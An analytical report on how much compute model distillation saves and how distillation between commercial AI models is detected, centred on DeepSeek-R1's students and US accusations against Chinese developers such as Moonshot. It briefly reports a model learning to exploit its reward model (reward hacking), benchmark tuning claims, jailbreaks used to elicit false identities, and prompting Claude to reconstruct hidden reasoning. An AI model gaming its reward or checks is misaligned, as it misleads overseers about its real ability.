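advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, the model has no difference between them to learn from. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's solutions instead gets a correct example every time.

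The student also gets feedback on every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this feedback carries more information as the text gets longer, while a single reward carries the same small amount however long the attempt is.

Post-training R1 took 147,000 H800 chip-hours. DeepSeek spent 101,000 of them on the preliminary model R1-Zero, 41,000 on R1 itself and 5,000 on creating the training samples. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on those samples two or three times takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, using the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 1,500 chip-hours, or 1% of R1's post-training. Including the 5,000 hours for the samples raises the share to about 4%.

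### Imitation before reasoning models

Earlier attempts to copy a closed model had gone badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse.

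Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question, the students came close to ChatGPT on such questions. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of relying on imitation.

DeepSeek had stronger base models, used almost 30 times as much text and discarded wrong answers. Its teacher model also wrote out its reasoning, so the students could learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of R1 used logical connectors and human-like phrases about as often as R1 did, which suggests it had picked up R1's way of working through problems.

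The 2023 findings about narrow skills and base models still hold, but the broader conclusion that imitation is a false promise was wrong for mathematics and programming.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 samples. To find out whether a teacher was necessary, it also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone. The tests included AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems:

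| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

At 32 billion parameters, distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on AIME, or nearly eight of the 30 problems, and probably took less compute. The reinforcement-learning run lasted over 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts ten operations per parameter for every token in such a run: two to generate the token, two to recompute its probability and six to update the model. DeepSeek doesn't give the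 average length of an attempt, but at 5,000 tokens, the run would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, four times as much as the fine-tuning.

This was only one run, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap. Model size also matters. Reinforcement learning took the much larger R1-Zero to 77.9% on AIME, but DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement. Distillation's advantage may therefore be largest for models too small to learn good reasoning through reinforcement learning alone.

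Smaller students do worse, by an amount that depends on the test. From 32 billion parameters to 1.5 billion, the score falls by 10 points on MATH, 28 on GPQA and 44 on AIME. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest student's 34% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The small drop on MATH understates the effect of size, because DeepSeek built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

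### Converting the scores into compute

Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

The mix of training samples explains part of the difference. Almost half of them, about 395,000, are mathematics problems, and only about 10,000 cover science and related subjects. GPQA also requires a lot of knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, which a model mostly acquires in pre-training. Competition mathematics requires fewer facts and more careful reasoning, which worked solutions can teach. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports the same pattern at a different stage of training.

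The conversion can also exaggerate the contrast. Suppose distillation adds 20 points on each of two tests. If ten times the pre-training compute normally adds 30 points on one of them, the gain there is worth

10^(20/30) ≈ 4.6 times the compute

If it normally adds only 10 points on the other, the same gain is worth 100 times the compute. A huge saving may therefore mean pre-training is a poor way to improve on that test.

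Much of the improvement on MATH doesn't require a teacher either. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 80.2% on MATH and 15.7% on AIME 2024. Measured from those scores, reinforcement learning alone achieved about four fifths of the distilled model's gain on MATH and just over half of its gain on AIME. The scores come from two different testers, but their results for the distilled model differ by at most about two points on each test. Comparing a distilled reasoning model with models that don't reason therefore overstates the teacher's contribution.

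### Whose compute to count

The savings so far leave out the cost of training the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied when distillation still pays once that cost is included. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. This was strict distillation during pre-training, with the students matching the teacher's probabilities. In simplified form, the total compute is

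C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The terms are, in order, the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's training text, and training the teacher.

In a hypothetical example, a student with 10 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Without a teacher, training an equally good model of the student's size would take an assumed 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

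| Compute counted | Total | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 5× less |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2× less |
| All of this and the teacher's training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21× more |

The same student therefore looks either very efficient or very wasteful, depending on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. In this example, the teacher would have to train 150 such students before distillation used less compute overall, unless the teacher also had other uses.

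Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation is better up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does just as well. A teacher that is too far ahead of the student produces a worse student than a weaker teacher would, because the student can't match its probabilities well.

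These results are about predicting text with access to the teacher's probabilities, so the exact thresholds may not apply to students that learn reasoning from written answers. But the accounting problem is the same. When a Chinese company buys answers from an American one, the American company has already trained the teacher for its own customers, and its data centres generate the answers. The Chinese company uses its own chips only to train the student.

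As with DistilBERT, counting only the student's training is correct for a follower, but the fivefold saving in the example depends on having the teacher.

### Evidence from whole models

The R1 results cover a few reasoning tests. For a broader picture, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Olmo 3 Think 32B was trained partly on reasoning written by other models. It used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and, because the two models are about the same size, about a sixth as much pre-training compute.

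Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues say only that it came close to Qwen 3. A later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored higher than Qwen 3 on MATH (96.2% vs. 95.4%) and AIME 2025 (78.1% vs. 70.9%), but lower on GPQA (57.5% vs. 67.3%). That version had another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, so distillation wasn't the only reason for its high scores.

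Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, because better data and other training methods also contributed. This is reasonable if the rest of the Allen Institute's methods were at least as efficient as Alibaba's. If they were less efficient, distillation could have saved more than a factor of six.

Small commercial models give a rougher comparison. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But votes are weak evidence of equal ability, as the 2023 imitation study showed, and the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. A smaller model may also train on more tokens, so the saving in training compute may be smaller than the difference in parameters suggests.

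From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Getting enough text isn't much of an obstacle, since the models distilled from R1 needed about 4 billion tokens and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

### Experiments in 2026

Newer experiments test longer tasks and other ways of using a teacher model. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on records of a teacher model working on software projects. The teacher first changed a program, then tried to reproduce the change from a written description. The researchers kept only the records in which the two versions of the change overlapped enough, which avoided the expense of running tests.

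The student solved 49.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, or 54.2% with a longer context window. Generating the data and training the student cost about $2,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that this is 26 times cheaper than an earlier reinforcement-learning project with equal results, or 53 times cheaper if they buy the teacher's output from Z.ai instead of running the teacher themselves. Both ratios compare dollars rather than FLOP and leave out the teacher's training. They also come from a comparison with a single project, so they don't show how much distillation saves in general.

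Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with a different method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on each token. At equal compute, students of a separately trained teacher generally did worse than students trained with reinforcement learning. On a programming test, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% after reinforcement learning with 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. When distilled from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the student peaked at 28.7% after more than a hundred times as much compute.

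One reason is that the students' answers grew to the maximum length, so every step took more compute. A different teacher can make answers shorter instead. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, the student learned its teacher's shorter style, and each step soon took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

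On-policy distillation also did better than reinforcement learning in Alibaba's results for Qwen 3. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, it reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 chip-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. But Liu and colleagues point out that comparing chip-hours doesn't show which method needs fewer operations. The evidence for a large saving is therefore better for fine-tuning on complete, correct solutions than for on-policy distillation. Fine-tuning is also the method ordinary customers can use, because they don't get the probabilities from a closed model that on-policy distillation needs.

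On-policy distillation saves compute when a company combines its own models. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled both into a single student. Even counting the teachers' training, this took 42% less compute than using reinforcement learning to train one model on both subjects to the same performance. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 were trained with the same approach, so a Chinese company that reports using distillation may not have used a foreign model as the teacher.

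A model that acts as its own teacher gains much less. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared seven such methods with plain reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Only one had a higher average score, 51.3 against 49.7, and it took 19% more chip-hours.

A teacher model can also judge answers. DeepSeek had its V3 model choose between pairs of answers, and used the choices to train a reward model that scored R1's helpfulness during reinforcement learning. The student must still generate all its own attempts, so this saves less compute than copying solutions. The student may also learn to exploit the judge's errors. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

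In *Muted Distillation* (2026), a teacher with 397 billion parameters scored the actions of much smaller student agents without access to their reasoning. When the teacher wrote its own reasoning before scoring, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 25% of tasks instead of 38% on one benchmark and 50% instead of 60% on another. A teacher can therefore give useful feedback on actions alone.

None of these experiments measures how much worse a student model performs when the developer hides the teacher's reasoning or shows only a summary of it. This is a serious gap, because developers of closed models can easily do either. R1's students were trained on its full reasoning, so their results may overstate how well distillation from a closed model works.

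### Whether a student can pass its teacher

R1's students all scored below R1 on the three tests. Shen and colleagues expect a student's ability to be largely limited by its teacher's, and think that further progress at the frontier may require reinforcement learning. They found a narrow exception in a student that specialised in Django, a widely used software project. It matched its teacher on Django after training on 8,000 records, while a student trained only on general data didn't match the teacher there even with twice as many.

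A student that starts out stronger can also learn from a weaker teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then transferring the resulting change in behaviour to a better model with 7 billion parameters. Training the small model took 160 hours on 32 chips and the transfer took four hours on eight, while training the larger model directly took 320 hours. The transfer method roughly halves the compute, but it requires the teacher's probabilities from before and after its training, which a closed developer doesn't normally sell.

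More often, a student needs further training of its own to surpass its teacher. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models to isolate the teacher's effect, and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. Epoch AI also expects companies that distil to still need to build their own training tasks and run reinforcement learning on them. This stage requires compute in addition to what distillation uses.

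## Traces of distillation in models, logs and documents

When researchers know which model taught which, experiments show how much compute distillation can save. With commercial models, outsiders first have to find out whether any distillation happened. They look for evidence in the finished models, in the logs of companies that sell access to possible teachers, and in published documents. Even clear evidence that a company trained on a rival's outputs may not show how much text it used or how much that improved its model.

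### Resemblance and mistaken identity

A model that has learned from ChatGPT's answers may call itself ChatGPT. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, looked for such mistakes in eight models. Developers train their models to give the right name, so the researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around that training. They asked each model who had developed it, where, and with which partners, and had another model judge whether the answers were false.

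DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave a false identity in about 25% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. Nearly a third of Qwen-Max's false answers involved Claude. When Lee and colleagues checked samples by hand, they agreed with at least 91% of the judge's strict decisions, so judging errors can't explain the result.

People have posted many chatbot answers online, and a developer that trains on the public web will pick some of them up without ever querying a rival's model. This text might be enough to make a model give a false identity. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results support it. Among base models, which have had no post-training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 29% of attempts, compared with 17% to 21% for three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It seems more likely that the test mostly detects AI-written text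 from the web than that Meta distilled more than Alibaba did.

The test can also miss real distillation. Microsoft deliberately trained its Phi-4 model on GPT outputs, but Phi-4 didn't have the highest score, apparently because Microsoft had cleaned up the data about the model's identity. Post-training cut the Qwen2.5 models' false answers about their identity to almost zero. When a model gives a false identity, another model's text probably reached its training data, but the answer doesn't show who put the text there or how much there was.

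Lee and colleagues also had a model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74. To check the method, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, and its score rose with each pass through the data. But they used the same questions for training and testing, which makes the similarity easy to detect.

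The method does badly on a harder test, the models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1. On mathematics problems, R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 3.77 for resemblance to R1 and 3.65 for resemblance to OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek didn't use to train it directly. R1 itself scored 4.68 for resemblance to o1-preview. Any cut-off between 3.77 and 4.68 would miss R1's real student but flag R1 as a student of o1-preview. The student lost most of its points on style, so differences in format may explain part of its low score. Even so, the score is a poor measure of how much one model learned from another.

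### Identifying the teacher

Other researchers have tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the outputs of one of five larger models. Comparing the wording of students and teachers worked barely better than guessing, scoring about 0.52 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

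Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. They labelled each word with its part of speech and found the 50 most common four-word patterns, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers by these patterns. It identified the right teacher for 51% to 71% of the students' texts, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. This is clear evidence of a trace, but anyone who based an accusation on it would often name the wrong teacher. The method also works only if the real teacher is among the candidates, and further training could weaken the patterns.

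A related approach, "slop forensics", builds a family tree of models from the words and phrases they overuse. Epoch AI says such a tree could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, partly because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

The best results come from comparing a student with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect text from each candidate teacher and measure how well both versions predict it:

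score = earlier version's loss − student's loss

A high score means that the student became much better at predicting that teacher's text. This invented example shows why the earlier version matters:

| | Earlier version's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A's text | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Teacher B's text | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The student predicts B's text better than A's, but only because B's text is easy for both versions of the student. The student's large improvement on A's text suggests that A is the teacher.

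Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 that improved. They also tested seven public models whose developers had trained them on R1's outputs. They used the method both to identify the teacher from a list of candidates and to detect whether the teacher was on the list at all. For the second task, they removed the real teacher from the list in half of the tests, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

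| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Name the teacher of 19 students, from four candidates | 100% |
| Name the teacher of seven public models, from ten candidates | 100% |
| The same, using only R1's final answers | 0% |
| Decide whether any candidate was the teacher, after calibration on the same teachers | 83% |
| The same, after calibration on other teachers | 61% |

The last two rows are lower because the method needs a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up. In the invented example, A leads B by 0.15. That lead would count as distillation under the best threshold for the researchers' own students, 0.067, but not under a threshold of 0.176 that they fitted to R1's public students. Calibrating on other teachers also produced false alarms for five of the 19 students. In a real dispute, investigators might have no known students of the suspected teacher to calibrate on.

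The third row shows a more serious problem. The method identifies R1's students by R1's long reasoning, and it fails completely with the final answers alone. Developers of closed models often hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes that developers rewrite the reasoning before customers see it. The method is therefore weakest for the kind of teacher that American companies accuse Chinese companies of copying.

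A correct match also doesn't show how much text the student trained on or how much it improved. In one experiment, the right teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 examples. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40% on MATH before distillation, 46% after learning from one teacher and 53% after learning from another, and the method identified the teacher in both cases.

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three disputed cases. The most convincing case is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they compared with a preview version released four months earlier. DeepSeek released R1 between the two, and R1 was clearly the best match. That would mean Alibaba learned from another Chinese company's open-weight model.

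For R1, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview both ranked near the top. The comparison model was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, so the score may reflect everything DeepSeek changed between the two models. A second test used o1's habit of writing unusual characters. The signal was 13 times as strong in R1 as in the highest-scoring of four student models that the researchers had trained on o1's outputs. A difference this large suggests that the test was also measuring something else, such as the poor match between R1 and the older model.

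For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, the top candidate teachers were two Chinese models, R1 and the QwQ preview. No suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS existed, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL instead, and they call the result highly uncertain. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, but the GPT-OSS result hardly favours the company. The team presents all three cases as preliminary.

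### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to its model's text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up a weaker version of the same preference.

Suppose a student chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, that is 510 instead of the expected 500, which could easily happen by chance. In 100,000 tokens, it is 51,000 instead of 50,000, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. The developer can therefore set the false-alarm rate in advance, which is not possible with tests of resemblance. The strength of the preference might also indicate roughly how much watermarked text the student used.

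A watermark can help detect distillation only if the teacher's developer added it before anyone collected the text. Rawat and colleagues also cite research showing that later training can often weaken or remove it. Even a genuine watermark doesn't prove that the student's developer collected the text directly from the teacher, because customers post the teacher's answers online.

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. His remark doesn't show what he meant by "watermarks". A secret statistical pattern would be strong evidence that American models' outputs reached the Chinese training data, but similar phrasing or Chinese models identifying themselves as American ones would be much weaker evidence.

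### What providers' logs show

Companies that sell access to models can see who sends requests and what they ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (about 640,000 a day).

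Anthropic linked the February campaigns to the three companies through network addresses, request metadata and other technical indicators. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

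These details are good evidence that the companies were collecting Claude's outputs. But outsiders can't check the attributions, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it supports export controls and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Accounts from two providers are stronger evidence than an account from one, although both companies compete with the same Chinese developers.

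Logs are the best source on the amount of text, but providers usually count exchanges, and training data is measured in tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax takes at least 10 million exchanges and multiplies them by 10,000 tokens each, a figure suggested by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. The result is 100 billion tokens. The table applies the same assumption to Anthropic's full counts and compares the results with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train R1's students:

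| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Compared with R1's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | a third |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8× |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 30× |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 67× |

The token figures are very rough. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's total would be only 13 billion. Agents also re-read their earlier work at every step, so if Anthropic counts each step as an exchange, the total could include the same text many times. On the other hand, Anthropic describes its counts as minimums, and it can't count campaigns it didn't detect or text that came from other providers. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop.

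Some exchanges produced grades or practice tasks rather than answers to copy. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to guide reinforcement learning, and companies also had Claude create tasks for their own models to practise on. Other requests were meant to obtain the reasoning that Anthropic doesn't show. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. Reasoning that Claude makes up afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, so it may also be less useful for training a student model.

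Even 130 billion tokens is less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Text on this scale could matter a lot in post-training, as Lambert thinks, but it couldn't replace pre-training.

A provider's logs record the text it sent, but not how much the student model improved. The number of exchanges also seems to be a poor guide to their effect. Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, and nearly 90 times as many as to DeepSeek, yet in Epoch AI's September data the three best Chinese models came from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This comparison is crude, because the companies started with different base models and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models.

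### Papers, patents and policies

Some Chinese researchers describe their use of American models openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the results. Three of the papers are:

- **Shanghai Jiao Tong University, November 2024:** The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
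- **Alibaba, April 2025:** The company's researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined it and used it to train smaller Qwen models.
- **Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, February 2026:** The researchers had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should share programming work, and trained a smaller model on the plans.

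In such papers, researchers name the teacher model. They also report the number of examples, which no test of a finished model can reliably determine. But the projects are small. The 5,000 answers from o1 are less than 1% of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. A company that breaches a contract by training its best model on a rival's outputs has good reason not to publish the details, so papers probably cover the least controversial uses of distillation best.

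The 300 documents show that the practice has spread from universities into industry. They can't be used to estimate what share of Chinese models depend on American ones, because Reuters was looking for documents about distillation. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, but the government documents contain no instruction for companies to use American models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

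People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents don't show who is right, because they describe separate projects rather than the training of the leading models.

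*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American policy institute SCSP, compiles the provider disclosures. It gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, although the figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. In its web summary, SCSP points out the mismatch and describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Because the report relies on the providers' disclosures, citing it as further confirmation of Anthropic's figures would count the same evidence twice.

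SCSP also charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about nine by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that such scores can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. The Alibaba campaign, the largest that Anthropic has disclosed, came more than a year after the gap was smallest, so it can't have caused the narrowing.

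### The accusation against Moonshot

In April 2026, the White House accused China of stealing American AI companies' secrets on an industrial scale. Kratsios argued at the time that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he said the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

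Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* notes that he didn't explain how the government knew, and Moonshot hadn't answered the outlet's questions by publication. The government may have intelligence or company logs that it can't publish. The public has only Kratsios's statement and Anthropic's finding in February that Moonshot had collected outputs from Claude. That finding makes the accusation more plausible, but it came months before Anthropic released Fable 5.

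The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic released the model 37 days before Moonshot released K3. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to switch it off worldwide for a time. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes much longer than a month, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs only in the last stages of training. They could still have helped, since fine-tuning on a few billion tokens is quick. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, but Kratsios named Fable.

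China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 27 July, saying that they lack any actual evidence and ignore how soon Chinese models appear after American ones (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The short interval is a good argument against the claim that a whole model was copied, but it doesn't rule out late fine-tuning. The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

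At least one American company has trained a model on a Chinese model's output. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). This supports the ministry's point that distillation is normal practice. It doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts, since Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use.

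In Chinese state media, Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) points to the new design features Moonshot has published, which reportedly made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. If that figure is right, Moonshot has made real advances of its own, but a company can invent a better architecture and also train it on a rival's answers. The dispute is over where K3's training text came from, which the published design doesn't show. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot hadn't disclosed K3's training data when it launched the model.

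Reuters reports that American and Chinese officials also discussed distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

### Whether weak cyber scores point to distillation

K3's cyber scores were weak for a model so good at programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this fits the accusation of distillation, since Anthropic's filters would keep advanced hacking out of any data copied from Claude.

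That argument requires K3 to be weaker at hacking than other models of similar general ability, and the evidence for this is thin. The Decoder compares K3 with the leading American models, which are also stronger overall. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 make a fairer comparison, because their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are within about a point of K3's:

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | ExploitBench |
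|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 158 | 41% |

K3 is only six to nine percentage points behind them. ExploitBench has just 41 tasks, and the American scores come from a separate CAISI report that may have used a different setup. Chance or testing differences could therefore account for much of this.

If K3 has a real weakness, distillation is only one possible cause. Moonshot may have left hacking out of the training data for safety reasons. K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing, which is some evidence against this explanation, because a company worried about misuse would probably also train its model to refuse. But a developer could filter the data without training the model to refuse.

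Different priorities are a simpler explanation. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, a third-party summary of K3's training, describes nine expert models that Moonshot trained with reinforcement learning for different subjects and levels of effort, then combined into one. If none of them specialised in writing exploits, K3 would be weaker at it wherever its other data came from. Moonshot may have preferred to use its limited compute on skills that more customers pay for.

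K3's other scores may also be too high. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports claims on social media that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks. Such tuning would make K3's programming look better than it is, and its hacking look weak by comparison.

This pattern fits several explanations, so it is only slight evidence of distillation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the probability that Moonshot distilled Claude starts at 50%, and weak cyber scores have an 80% chance of appearing with distillation and a 60% chance without it. Seeing weak scores then raises the probability of distillation only to 57%. The evidence would be strong only if such scores were rare in models that hadn't learned from Claude. GLM-5.2 did even worse than K3 on the same tests, though Anthropic's disclosures don't name its developer, Z.ai.

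Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also makes the explanation less convincing. It was released three months later and performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. If Claude's filters had been holding Moonshot back, the company soon found another way to teach its models these skills.

A better test would compare K3's answers to security questions that Claude's filters allow with its answers to equally hard ones that they block. If K3 did much worse on the blocked questions, distillation would be a good explanation, because a developer choosing its own priorities would be unlikely to neglect the same questions that Claude's filters block. If K3 were equally weak on both, the other explanations would fit better.

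## How much is invention, copying or distillation

Several analysts have tried to estimate, mostly by judgement, how much Chinese models owe to invention, copying and distillation. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined in detail whether the three together could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

### Epoch AI's three routes

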